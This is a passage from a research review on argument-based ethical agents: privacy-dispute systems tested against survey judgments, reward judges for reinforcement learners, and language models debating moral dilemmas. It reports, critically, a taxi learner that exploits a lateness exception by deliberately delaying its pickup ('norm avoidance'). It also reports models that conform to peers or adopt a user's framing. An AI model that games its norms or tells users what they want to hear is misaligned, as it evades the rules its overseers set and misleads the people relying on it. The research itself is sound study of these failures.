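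Every argument uses up part of an agent's fixed privacy budget. An agent loses the dispute when it has no reply left or when every reply it has would exceed its budget. In the second case, it gives up the seat without being persuaded, and the two agents "agree to disagree".

This leads to two measures of fairness. A result is *objectively* unfair if it differs from what the shared rules would give if both agents knew everything. It is *subjectively* unfair if the loser still has an argument that is good as far as it knows, but that it could not use without disclosing too much. A result can be objectively fair but subjectively unfair, because the winner may never have disclosed the fact that would have answered the loser's last argument.

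Raymond and colleagues compared four strategies for choosing a reply:

- *random*: any reply the agent can afford;
- *minimum cost*: the reply that reveals the least sensitive information;
- *offensive*: the reply that attacks the most other arguments;
- *defensive*: the reply that the fewest other arguments attack.

The first test of these strategies used 1,900 randomly generated sets of rules, each with 50 arguments and about 400 attacks. In every trial, 50 agents argued in pairs, with privacy costs of 1 to 20 for each argument and budgets from 0 to 59. The defensive strategy did best on both kinds of fairness. An argument with few attackers is more likely to end the dispute, so neither side has to reveal much more.

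All four strategies did badly when budgets were close to zero, because the agents could hardly say anything. With large budgets, subjective unfairness disappeared, but some results still differed from those under full information. Raymond and colleagues attribute this mainly to their standard of comparison, which favours whoever already has the resource. Under that standard, a challenger has to overcome every objection, while a dialogue follows only one chain of replies.

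The second test had 16 simulated speedboats, eight from each direction, which argued about right of way as they approached each other. Their shared rules covered 13 properties, including cargo, military rank and emergencies. More sensitive facts took longer to clear for release, so a costly dispute delayed the losing boat's turn. If the two boats spent a combined total of *z* out of 60 on privacy, the loser began to turn at this distance:

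1,000 − 900 × *z*/60 metres.

A dispute that cost 30 therefore left 550 metres in which to turn, and one that used the whole budget left only 100.

Over 100 runs for each strategy, the minimum cost strategy did worst on every measure of fairness and passenger comfort. When the boats could argue without a limit, those using it also gave up the most privacy. The least sensitive facts tended to be the weakest arguments, so these boats disclosed several of them before reaching a decisive one. The offensive and defensive strategies performed about equally well, gave smoother rides and almost eliminated subjective unfairness. To protect its privacy, an agent may therefore do better to disclose one important fact at the start than several minor ones.

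However, a result is "objectively fair" in these tests if it follows the shared rules, however bad those rules are. In the speedboat rules, having a head of state on board outranks every emergency, so a burning boat would have to give way to a boat carrying one, and this would count as perfectly fair. The tests also don't show whether a boat could gain by lying or by using a different strategy from its opponent, because every boat told the truth and both sides always used the same strategy.

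### Judges that train a learning agent

Agents can also use arguments to train another agent. *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems*, a set of slides by one of the researchers involved, motivates this approach by arguing that designers may not know the correct action in advance but can judge an action once an agent has taken it. Reinforcement learning can then use those judgments to train the agent.

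AJAR, short for "A Judging Agents-based RL-framework", has one judging agent for each moral value. Alcaraz, who helped develop it, describes how a judge evaluates an action.

1. The judge has a graph of arguments. Some count in favour of an action, some count against it, and neutral ones can only defeat other arguments.
2. After the learner acts, the judge keeps the arguments that apply to the resulting situation and finds the grounded extension.
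3. It counts the accepted arguments for and against the action. One possible score is the number in favour divided by the total of both, or 1/2 if there are none of either.
4. The system combines all the judges' scores with the reward for the learner's ordinary task, and the learner updates its behaviour from the resulting number.

For a judge concerned with environmental sustainability, high gas emissions count against an action. A neutral argument that the machine rarely runs could defeat this objection. The accepted set would then contain no arguments for or against the action, and the score would be 1/2 instead of 0.

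*AJAR* (2023) applies the framework to a smart grid, where learning agents decide how to use, store and buy electricity. A doctoral thesis chapter, *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, describes experiments with AJAR and with a related system whose judges use logical rules. Those judges are simplified versions of the agents that Cointe and colleagues designed to judge one another. In the experiments, the learning agents could learn correctly from both types of judge. Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2023) found that learning agents trained by rule-based judges also adapted when the rules changed.

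These tests show that learners follow their judges, so how well the learners behave depends on how good the judges' rules are. Under one example rule, buying up to 100 watts counts as good for the grid's autonomy and buying more counts as bad. A household that needed 101 watts to heat a sick person's room would break this rule.

Combining the scores also loses information. In an example from the thesis chapter, which uses the rule-based system, one judge gives an action a score of 1 and another gives it 1/3. The learner receives only the average, 2/3, so it cannot determine which value it neglected. Alcaraz also objects that a learner can trade off a moral score against success at its task. That may be acceptable when values compete, but not when a norm is meant to be binding. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) objects more broadly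 that training by reward assumes the right action is always the one with the highest expected return.

### What the Pinocchio pipeline adds

Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, replaces the single-value judges with avatars of stakeholders, like those in the Jiminy advisor. The avatars argue about whether a norm applies to what the learner has just done. Suppose a self-driving taxi stops on the road, which a norm forbids. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are exempt. The law's avatar replies that the exemption does not hold when a parking space is nearby. If there is one, the norm applies and the system records a violation.

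The learner separately estimates the reward and the number of violations that each action will lead to. It considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one with the highest expected reward. In Alcaraz's example, the taxi is about to collect a passenger in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
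| Drive to a parking space at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to the parking space at 50 km/h. If a violation had only reduced its reward by 10 points, it would have stopped on the road, earning 90 points instead of 60. A penalty of more than 40 points would have prevented that, but the reward for a more valuable passenger could still have outweighed it.

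Engineers can remove the avatars after training, which helps keep the stakeholders' norms private. After an accident, investigators could reconnect the avatars to find out which norms applied. The thesis also introduces ARIA, an algorithm that learns the exceptions to known norms from records of behaviour, so people have fewer exceptions to write by hand. Alcaraz tested its accuracy on standard classification datasets.

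The tests of π-NoCCHIO used one taxi on a grid of 100 squares, with two stakeholders and norms against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. Each of the two main tests ran for two million training steps and took about ten minutes on an ordinary laptop processor. Finding the grounded extension of a much larger graph, with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks, took 6 milliseconds on average.

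| Version of the test | Result |
|---|---|
| Every step costs the taxi time | It learned to avoid violations and earned 77 points out of a possible 79 |
| Time costs nothing until the taxi has a passenger | It committed no violations and earned the maximum of 140.5 points |
| The speed limit sometimes applies despite an exception | It learned to obey the limit in those cases |
| Crossing one square of pavement saves time | The strict version avoided the short cut; a version that tolerated one violation took it and earned more |

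Despite the perfect score in the second test, the taxi exploited an exception to the speed limit. The exception applied to taxis that were running late, and in the evening a taxi with a passenger counted as late. Because waiting carried no penalty, the taxi put off collecting its passenger until the evening, when it was allowed to drive fast. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and compares several remedies for it in small test environments. The avatars recorded no violation because they judge only the taxi's current situation, and none had an argument that a taxi cannot use lateness as an excuse when it chose to be late.

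## Privacy disputes: systems tested against people's judgments

In the simulations, other programs decided whether a reason was good enough. Researchers have also compared argument-based agents with people's judgments, mostly in disputes about photos. For example, one person in a group photo wants to post it, and another doesn't want strangers to see it. Social networks usually leave the choice to whoever uploads the photo. The others can remove their tags or complain, but by then people may have seen it.

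Privacy disputes are a practical test for agents that argue under ethical constraints. They set one person's freedom to share against another's privacy, and the wrong decision can hurt someone. They are also common. About a third of the 988 people surveyed by Fogues, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2016) in *Sharing Policies in Multiuser Privacy Scenarios* had experienced one. Each dispute has only a few possible decisions, and people need no training to say which one they think is right.

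### PriArg and the festival wristband

*An Argumentation Approach for Resolving Privacy Disputes in Online Social Networks* (Kökciyan, Yaglikci and Yolum, 2016) presents PriArg, a system in which a software agent represents each user. Each agent holds facts, inference rules, and privacy rules that describe the posts its user would refuse. The agents use assumption-based argumentation.

In the main example, Alice wants to post a photo of Bob with an Oktoberfest wristband, and Bob does not want people to know he went to a festival. The two agents pass the case back and forth, each adding whatever it can find against the other's assumptions.

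| Agent | What it adds | Decision if the dialogue stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's | The photo's details, and the assumption that she may post it | Post |
| Bob's | Bob refuses posts that place him at a festival, and an Oktoberfest object does so unless it is ordinary. It assumes that the wristband is not ordinary | Don't post |
| Alice's | Anything on sale in a shop is ordinary. It assumes that a shop called Gifty sells the wristband | Post |
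| Bob's | A shop has closed if its only website is down. It assumes that Gifty has one website and that it is down | Don't post |
| Alice's | Gifty has a second website | Post |

Each new argument reverses the decision. At the end, nothing attacks the argument about the second website, so it defeats the claim that Gifty has closed. The argument that the wristband is ordinary therefore survives and defeats Bob's refusal. Since neither agent has anything to add, Alice's agent runs the calculation and posts the photo. The attacks form a chain with no cycles, so the grounded, preferred and stable rules all give this result.

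The agents had to get some of this information from other agents. Alice's agent knew the rule about shops but had to ask another agent whether any shop sold the wristband. Bob's agent got its rule about websites, and both assumptions, from the agent of a friend called David. PriArg lets agents choose whom to ask and replace a revealing reason with a vaguer one, such as "leisure" instead of "festival". In the tests, however, they asked for everything they could use and hid nothing relevant.

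Some of the arguments are weak. A shop that has closed may already have sold hundreds of wristbands, and Alice's last rule checks that a second web address exists but not that it works. PriArg cannot detect either weakness unless someone writes a rule for it.

### How PriArg compared with survey answers

Kökciyan and colleagues interviewed 36 people from a university computer engineering department and told them to judge by the information in the scenario, not by their own privacy preferences. Another 68 people, recruited through Facebook, answered an online version. Both groups judged the first four stages of the dispute, but not the last.

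| Stage | PriArg's decision | Interviewees who would post | Online respondents who would post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice does not consult Bob | Post | 83% | 65% |
| Bob objects | Don't post | 6% | 7% |
| Alice replies that a shop sells the wristband | Post | 53% | 21% |
| Bob replies that the shop has closed | Don't post | 3% | 7% |

Kökciyan and colleagues conclude that PriArg's decisions mostly match people's, but a much simpler rule, posting a photo unless somebody in it objects, does about as well. This veto rule agrees with the online majority at all four stages, while PriArg agrees at three. Averaged over the stages, 82% of online respondents agree with the veto rule and 68% with PriArg. Among the interviewees, the figures are 81% and 82%. The only evidence here that arguing improves on a veto is that, once Alice had mentioned the shop, 19 interviewees would post the photo and 17 would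 not.

The interviewers noticed that people often chose not to post, to be safe. Some respondents thought that only a very strong argument should override Bob's concern, and others thought the argument about the shop was weak. Kökciyan and colleagues suggest that a cautious agent could accept only arguments that belong to every extension. This would not help when Alice mentions the shop, because the graph then has only one preferred extension, and it contains the argument for posting. They also suggest giving Bob's argument a higher priority, which would work because Alice's attack on it would then fail.

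### Whether reasons change people's answers

Fogues and colleagues tested the effect of reasons more directly. Each participant saw five photos and chose who should be able to see each one: everyone, common friends of the people in it, or only the people in it. Participants answered first from the photo and its background, then after learning what each of three people wanted, and finally after reading their reasons.

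The reasons appealed to good consequences, bad consequences or an exceptional occasion. In one scenario, three friends disagree about a photo from a bachelor party on a boat. Mark wants to keep it among themselves because there were girls at the party and people might get the wrong idea. John wants everyone to see it because it is unlike any other picture. Fogues and colleagues combined 12 photos with different preferences and reasons to produce 2,160 scenarios. They also trained a program to predict the participants' choices.

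| What participants knew | Everyone | Common friends | Only the people in it | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo and background | 26.5% | 36.0% | 37.5% | 54.6% |
| Preferences as well | 15.4% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 60.2% |
| Reasons as well | 16.1% | 39.2% | 44.7% | 61.4% |

Learning the preferences made participants noticeably more cautious, but learning the reasons changed each total by less than two percentage points. The published totals do not show how many people changed their answers, because changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

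The type of reason does seem to have mattered. In the statistical models, arguments for keeping the photo among the people in it reduced the odds of choosing "everyone" over "only the people in it". Each argument that sharing would have bad consequences divided those odds by about 15, while an argument that the occasion was exceptional divided them by about three. These estimates come from separate models, so the comparison is rough.

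Adding reasons also raised the prediction program's F1 score, which combines two measures of accuracy, from 0.563 to 0.588. The score was 0.537 with the photo and background alone, and both increases were statistically significant. However, a program that always guessed the most common answer would also have improved, from 37.5% correct to 43.8% and then 44.7%. The trained program's lead over it stayed at about 17 percentage points, so much of the improvement may reflect more people choosing the same answer.

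Participants said they would be more confident about choosing a policy if they knew everyone's reasons. Their self-reports were not always reliable, though. For example, they rated the mood of a photo as important, but it had no significant effect on their choices. The survey also allowed only one round of reasons, so it provides no evidence of how people respond when someone answers an argument, as Alice and Bob's agents do.

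### Winning the dispute or concealing the reasons

Arguing about privacy can itself reveal private information. For example, Bob's agent has to mention the festival to explain why the photo should stay private. *PACCART* (Di Scala and Yolum, 2023) presents an agent that builds on PriArg's approach but controls how much it discloses.

PACCART can sort its rules and premises into levels by how much its user wants to conceal them. It starts with the least private level, and when it has nothing left to use at one level, it either moves to the next or gives up. Bob's agent might begin with "Bob doesn't post pictures of his social life", then mention the festival, and only as a last resort reveal that he had told his employer he was ill.

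Three settings control this behaviour.

- *Scope* is how much the agent says in each turn, such as its shortest useful argument or all of them.
- *Division* is how finely it sorts its information into levels.
- *Dedication* is the probability that it moves to the next level when it runs out of arguments. With a dedication of 75%, an agent with four levels is willing to go as far as the last one with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. With ten levels, the probability is 0.75⁹, or about 7.5%.

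Di Scala and Yolum tested 80 combinations of these settings. They generated 200 cases, each with up to 20 arguments, and ran every pairing of combinations on every case, for a total of 80 × 80 × 200 = 1,280,000 simulated disputes. Saying less in each turn improved both the win rate and the share of information that stayed private. Agents with finer division or lower dedication protected more information but lost more disputes. Reducing dedication from 25% to zero lowered the win rate sharply and protected little extra information.

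Another simulation gave agents different settings for five types of user, based on how much the users knew and cared about privacy. The agent for the most privacy-minded users concealed the most and won the least, while the agent for the least concerned concealed the least and won the most. Di Scala and Yolum consider this equitable because the average of the win rate and the concealment rate was between 0.6 and 0.7 for all five. An agent without personal settings won only 18.5% of its disputes and concealed 66% of its information.

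But that average treats a lost dispute and a revealed reason as equally bad. If Bob's agent protects his reasons and loses, Alice posts the photo, which may reveal the same thing to many more people. Someone who cares deeply about privacy might prefer an agent that tells Alice everything and wins. The generated cases could not show this, because losing had no consequences for anyone. An agent that withholds arguments can also lose a dispute it should win, as in the argument over the priority seat.

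### Trust in a described agent

Di Scala and Yolum also surveyed 105 people, who read descriptions of PACCART and rated how much they would trust it, from 1 (strongly distrust) to 5 (strongly trust). The participants did not use the agent or see it settle a dispute of their own.

| Description | Mean trust |
|---|---|
| Basic agent | 2.86 |
| With control over disclosure | 2.94 |
| With settings adapted to the user | 3.17 |
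| Full agent, which can also work in teams and explain its actions | 3.47 |
| Basic agent, rated again at the end | 2.36 |

The last row is a reason to treat the others with caution. The basic agent had not changed, yet its rating fell by 0.50 after people read about the extra features. The full agent's rating was 0.61 higher than the basic agent's first rating, which is not much more than that drop. Respondents may have been judging each description against the earlier ones, and a list of improvements also signals which version the researchers expect people to prefer. Showing each version to a separate group would have avoided both problems.

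The full agent's gain was not statistically significant among the most privacy-minded respondents, but there were only eight of them. They distrusted every version, giving none a mean rating above 2.13. In follow-up interviews with eight people, two said their trust would depend on who made the agent, which better arguments would not change.

### When the context changes what is appropriate

PriArg's users can refuse a post for any reason. *Contextual Integrity for Argumentation-based Privacy Reasoning* (Ogunniye and Kökciyan, 2023) is based instead on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a doctor may tell another doctor about a patient in an emergency, but not the patient's employer.

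The framework records the context, the people's roles, the type of information, and the norms for sharing it. When a norm conflicts with a user's preference, a dialogue begins, sometimes between users and their own agents. In one example, Alice is Bob's friend, his colleague, and an emergency responder. She wants to know where he is after a gas explosion near his home.

1. Bob's agent proposes sharing his location with her.
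2. Bob objects that he does not share it with friends.
3. The agent replies that an explosion makes this an emergency, in which Alice has a different role.
4. Bob does not reply, so the agent shares his location.

The conclusion is reasonable if the report is true and Bob has read the message. But the protocol treats his silence as a sign that he has no further objection, and someone caught in an explosion may be unable to answer. Bob can dispute that he is in the emergency or that Alice is a responder, but not the rule that leads from those facts to an emergency context, because the framework makes such rules strict.

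In the other example, Bob has had an accident at work. Charlie, an administrator, wants to give Bob's salary details to Alice, the health and safety manager, so that Bob can receive compensation. Bob's agent refuses until Charlie's agent mentions the accident. A false report of an accident would have the same effect, and Ogunniye and Kökciyan accept that the system should discount information from malicious or incompetent agents. They argue that the framework's accepted conclusions are consistent, but they offer no user study. The examples therefore show how the framework represents a change of context, but not whether people agree with the result.

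### ELVIRA's user study

ELVIRA, another privacy agent, looks for a compromise on who should see a photo. For each possible audience, it estimates how much each person in the photo would gain or lose and how well the choice fits that person's ranking of four values: getting one's own way, making others happy, security and openness to compromise. It multiplies these two numbers for each person and adds the results to score the audience. It then uses a version of Atkinson and Bench-Capon's argument scheme, with critical questions about whether another audience would score higher, promote better values or be easier for the others to accept.

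The agents share all their information and the highest total score normally wins, so the arguments do more to explain the choice than to make it. Oddly, the scoring formula can also count a better fit with someone's values against an audience. If an audience takes 2 points from someone, their score is −2 when it promotes their values by 1, but −10 when it promotes them by 5.

ELVIRA's developers tested its recommendations on 335 people. Participants imagined themselves in six photo disputes with two other people, whose preferences the program had generated. The developers randomly assigned each participant to ELVIRA or to one of three alternatives. The first considered only gains and losses, the second considered only values, and the third let the uploader decide, as on Facebook.

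| Alternative | Was ELVIRA's recommendation more acceptable to participants? | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Only gains and losses | Yes | 0.18 |
| Uploader decides | Yes | 0.25 |
| Only values | No significant difference overall | n/a |

By convention, effects of about 0.2 are small. Participants also thought the other people in the photo would be more likely to accept ELVIRA's recommendations than those of the first two alternatives, with effect sizes of 0.29 and 0.30.

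ELVIRA did much better when participants rated how satisfying its output was. It was the only system with a positive average on all eight questions. But several questions were about how well the output explained the tool, and ELVIRA gave a detailed explanation with each recommendation. In an earlier test with 64 people, the developers kept the recommendation the same and varied only the explanation, and people were more satisfied when they got an explanation. The higher ratings may therefore come from the explanations rather than better decisions.

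### No field trials since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a deployment or field trial of an argument-based privacy agent since 2024. Recent research on privacy agents is still testing concepts. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) asked users to rank design ideas presented as storyboards. One highly ranked idea was an agent that periodically checks in with its user and adjusts old posts to match new preferences, such as those of a man who posted many pictures as a teenager and has since become more careful. This agent handles one person's changing wishes, not a dispute between people, and the ranking, like PACCART's survey, measured reactions to a description.

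The problem is also spreading beyond photos. Augmented reality headsets may record their surroundings, and Rajaram, Chen and Nebeling (2025) point out that either the user or the owner of the space sets the rules for everyone else there. In a hospital, a visual aid that helps one patient may record others, but a ban on recording could harm the patient who needs the aid. An agent for each person could raise such objections before the recording starts, but it would have far less time than Alice and Bob had.

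### What agreement with a survey proves

If nearly everyone rejected a system's decisions, its designers would have good reason to look for a mistake. Agreement is weaker evidence that the decisions are ethical, partly because people may not share a single answer. In Fogues and colleagues' survey, everyone who judged the same scenario chose the same policy in 63% of scenarios. Two people choosing at random, in the same proportions as the final answers, would have agreed about 38% of the time. People therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but in more than a third of the scenarios any decision would have gone against somebody's view.

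The respondents were also outsiders, or were imagining themselves in the photo, so the decision did not affect them. Fogues and colleagues chose this approach because people are reluctant to show researchers sensitive photos, and groups of friends who have disagreed about one are hard to recruit. But Bob may have a reason for privacy that respondents would underrate, and a majority in favour of posting would not protect him from the consequences.

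Counting agreements also treats all mistakes alike. It penalises Fogues and colleagues' program equally for showing a photo to too many people or too few, although they acknowledge that showing it to too many may do more harm. Oversharing is also harder to correct, because a user can show the photo to more people later but cannot make anyone forget it.

Finally, people can agree with a decision without accepting the argument for it. Almost all of PriArg's respondents opposed posting the photo after Bob said that the shop had closed, but almost all had already opposed it when he first objected, so they may have cared about his objection rather than the shop. Researchers could check this by giving some respondents an irrelevant argument of the same length. A stronger test would let groups of friends use an agent on their own photos, compare it with a simple veto, and a month later ask the people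 who lost the argument whether they still thought the decision was fair.

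## Language models that argue about ethics

Large language models could remove much of the manual work that has kept ethical cases small. A model can read a hospital's privacy policy as written, argue from it in ordinary language, and answer an objection that nobody foresaw.

However, ordinary language is less precise than a formal protocol. In an example from Dignum and Dignum, someone wants to avoid a visitor to their university, so they have a software agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should only look up the time in its own records, but it might write to the visitor and mention who wants to know. Older agent languages had different message types for these two requests, but an agent that receives the question in English has to guess which one the sender meant.

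Free discussion also has no fixed rule for deciding who wins. In Dung's frameworks, an agent cannot accept an argument, however well phrased, while an attack on it goes unanswered. A language model may give up a well-supported position because the other side writes fluently, because all the other agents disagree, or because it was instructed to reach a consensus. Only experiments can show how often the better-supported argument still wins.

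### How discussion changes moral judgments

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested six models on moral dilemmas, first alone and then in groups. Alone, a model wrote one argument and rated how acceptable a decision was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In a group, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, aiming to reach a consensus. Each copy then wrote a private reflection and gave a final rating.

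The main set of dilemmas included personal ones, where someone harms a person directly, such as by pushing one person to their death to save five, and impersonal ones, such as flipping a switch with the same result. Groups of models found the harmful act more acceptable than single models did in the personal dilemmas, but the two did not differ significantly in the impersonal ones.

In the study's statistical model, discussion multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by e^β. The estimate of β for personal dilemmas was 0.594, so discussion multiplied the odds by about 1.8. A language model that rated 20% of such acts above 4 when alone would do so for about 31% after discussion. Pairs and groups of three shifted by similar amounts, but the shift varied a good deal between language models.

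| Model | Effect of discussion (β) | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 (significant only in groups of three) | 1.8 |

When rating personal dilemmas alone, GPT-4.1 gave the lowest average rating, 2.66, and QwQ gave the highest, 3.56. Both averages are on the disapproving side of the scale, so much of the shift was probably from stronger to weaker disapproval.

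The paper prints one discussion in full. In the scenario, an enemy doctor in wartime orders a parent to hand over one of two children for lethal experiments, and will take both if the parent refuses. Two agents discussed whether it is acceptable for the parent to choose a child. Their ratings were 2 and 3 in the first round, 4 and 5 in the second, and 6 and 6 by the fifth. In private afterwards, one agent raised its rating to 7.

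By the end of the first round, the agents had given the main reasons, that the parent acts under coercion and can save one child. In the second round they added the idea of "moral resilience". After that they mostly repeated themselves, and each treated the other's higher rating as a reason to raise its own. They took the trauma to the parent and the surviving child, which might have counted against the choice, as a sign of the human capacity to heal. Neither agent defended the original rating. In Dung's frameworks, repeating an argument adds nothing to the graph, so it cannot change the verdict.

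### Possible causes of the shift

Groups of people also become more willing to sacrifice one person for several. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rokosz and colleagues that attributed this to greater sensitivity to consequences and found no sign that people in groups cared less about norms. The effect of being in a group seemed to vary between models. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a norm when doing so had the best consequences, while QwQ favoured the best outcome more generally. Llama 3.3 became more favourable to some actions with the worst outcome.

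The paper also suggests that some groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but its figures do not clearly support this. The text reports that impartial concern rose across the models as a whole, but in the table it falls for five of the six models, significantly for three, while willingness to cause harm rises for five. If the signs in the table are reversed, impartial concern rose but willingness to cause harm fell, which is hard to reconcile with the main result. The cause therefore remains unclear.

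There are also simpler explanations, since only the groups were told to reach a consensus and only they revised their answers over several rounds. The study did not test one model working alone and reconsidering its answer six times, which would have separated the effect of discussion from the effect of writing more.

The shift also varied with the kind of dilemma. In a separate set that compared harmful actions with harmful inaction, discussion made Qwen2.5 less willing to endorse the actions, and made Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 less willing to endorse the inaction. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. The safest conclusion is that copies of a model can reach a different moral judgment by talking to each other, even without new information.

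### Conformity and voting

Models may also change their answers simply because others disagree. Keshmirian and colleagues cite Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), who found that models under social influence tend to conform to their peers' answers. They also cite Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025), who found that groups of models tend to align their beliefs, which can amplify bias.

The paper's text analysis is consistent with this. An automatic classifier labelled 12% of the arguments that models wrote alone as expressing approval, compared with 33% of those written in groups. The share labelled as expressing disapproval fell from 4% to 1%. However, the classifier cannot distinguish approval of the decision from politeness towards another agent, and the agents in the printed discussion began nearly every turn by expressing appreciation for what the other had written.

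Voting combines the answers of several models with less computation than debate. Each model answers without seeing the others' answers, and the most common answer is chosen. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) reviews comparisons of debate and voting on questions with known answers. It cites Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), who found that voting accounts for most of the improvement that researchers had credited to debate. In their model of debate, beliefs form a martingale, meaning that the expected belief after a round equals the belief before it. If a group has a 60% chance of being right before a round, it still has a 60% chance on average afterwards. Other studies in the review found that models grow more confident during a debate without getting better at judging when they are right.

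The moral ratings tended to rise in personal dilemmas, so they did not behave like a martingale. Debate may therefore shift moral judgments in a consistent direction, even though it does little to improve accuracy on questions where accuracy can be measured. A system that lets agents discuss an ethical question could at least record each agent's judgment beforehand, so people can see how much the discussion changed it.

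### Training models to reach agreement

The agents in that study were copies with no assigned values. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposed values and trained the model to resolve the conflict. They used 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that minimises cost and one that maximises quality, or one that follows protocol strictly and one that improvises. Another language model wrote 1,100 dilemmas for the copies to discuss, ranging from which patient should get the last ventilator to what to do about a colleague who takes credit for shared ideas.

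Training repeated the following steps on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model.

1. Two copies of the model receive a dilemma and opposed personas. Only one copy learns from the exchange.
2. They negotiate for up to seven turns. After each turn, GPT-4o-mini decides whether they have agreed on one concrete course of action. It may say yes while minor details are still open.
3. If they agree, the learning copy summarises the solution and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. If they don't, the score is 0.
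4. The model goes through the same dilemma eight times. Training makes the wording of the better-scoring dialogues more likely and that of the others less likely.

The score measures how far a solution expands people's knowledge, power, vitality and concern for others' wellbeing. This standard, called "Collective Agency", comes from the team's earlier research.

This scoring puts heavy pressure on agents to agree. Suppose seven of the eight dialogues score 4 and one ends without agreement, which scores 0. The average is 3.5, so each success is 0.5 above it and the failure is 3.5 below. Training then pushes against the failed dialogue seven times as hard as it pushes towards any one success. An agent that rightly refuses a bad deal still gets 0, while one that accepts it gets whatever score the judge gives the deal.

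During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. The researchers then compared the trained model with the original and with a version trained on the same standard without negotiation. GPT-5.2 picked the better of two answers, and a win counted only if it picked the same answer after their order was reversed. The table shows the share of wins when the models' wording could vary at random, as it did during training.

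| Comparison | Resolving conflicts | Collective Agency on the same conflicts | Collective Agency on open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by negotiation vs original | 63.0% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| Trained without negotiation vs original | 41.8% | 58.0% | 68.7% |
| Trained by negotiation vs trained without | 72.8% | 51.4% | 40.4% |

Training a model on a value without any opponent (second row) made it better at promoting that value but worse at resolving conflicts. Its proposals tended to fit the value but were often impractical. However, the conflict test closely resembled the dilemmas in the negotiation training, which gave the negotiating model an advantage.

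One test case raises doubt about what counts as resolving a conflict. A therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wants to protect the client's confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The negotiation-trained model recommends guiding the client towards a voluntary confession, and GPT-5.2 preferred this to the original model's plan for anonymous disclosure through a lawyer. A voluntary confession would satisfy both personas, but the dilemma is hard because the client may refuse. The therapist must then either break a confidence or leave an innocent person in prison, and the recommendation doesn't address that choice.

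Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that fast agreement may be premature compromise and that no people evaluated the results. They did not test which part of the training helped, so the gains might come from practising on dilemmas rather than from negotiating. They also did not compare negotiation with free debate or a vote.

### Rewarding good arguments

If a dilemma has an easy compromise, a model can score well without weighing the duties against each other. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), three Google DeepMind researchers, used a logic solver to exclude such dilemmas. They had a language model find conflicts of duty in four classic novels and write each as a situation and two duties. The solver then checked that someone in that situation could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of the 185 candidates passed.

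The October 2026 study tested whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well. For each dilemma, a small version of Gemma 4 wrote eight arguments from an assigned point of view, such as utilitarianism or the ethics of care. The same model then compared every pair of arguments for quality, once in each order, for a total of 56 comparisons. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments earned a higher reward for winning more comparisons and a lower one for being longer than the others.

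The model was a reasonable judge of arguments at the start. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it chose the same argument regardless of which came first about two-thirds of the time. In those cases, it chose the one people preferred 78.5% of the time. Where people's preference was strongest, it agreed with them 93.3% of the time. The model was therefore rewarded for qualities that people also recognise in a good argument.

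Training made the model's writing more like a verdict. It used "must" and "should" much more often, gave fewer reasons beginning with "because", and conceded less to the other side. The researchers then tested the model on tasks it had not seen in training.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
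| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator of a conflict, whichever party is narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the way a user has framed a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Changes its preference between two people's arguments when they swap places | 29.9% | 38.5% |

After training, the model was more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but it was still likely to tell both parties to a quarrel that they were right. It also accepted users' framing more often, and the increase was even bigger when a larger model re-scored the same replies. Its choice of morals for fables got slightly worse. Oddly, although the training made its own verdicts steadier, it made the model less steady when judging other people's arguments (last row).

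De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise available, which is whatever the user has just told it. They did not test this explanation directly. The same pattern was more extreme when they skipped the training and instead showed the model four carefully chosen examples. Only 2.1% of its verdicts then depended on the order of the options, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. Its tendency to side with the narrator did fall, to 26.8%, but four arbitrary examples did not reduce it.

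These results weaken the case for treating a persuasive argument as evidence of sound judgment. Training rewarded qualities people value in arguments, but none of the tests that could catch a bad moral judgment improved. The decline was small, though, and choosing the moral of a fable tests reading as well as ethics. The study also trained only one small model, once in each version, and no people rated the arguments it wrote after training.

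The finding matters for agents that represent different people, because each agent receives its own user's account first. An agent that argues fluently from whatever account it receives may be a good advocate but would be a poor judge. Formal argumentation would not automatically fix this. A Dung framework gives the same result regardless of the order in which arguments arrive, but it accepts an argument with a false premise if no other argument attacks it.

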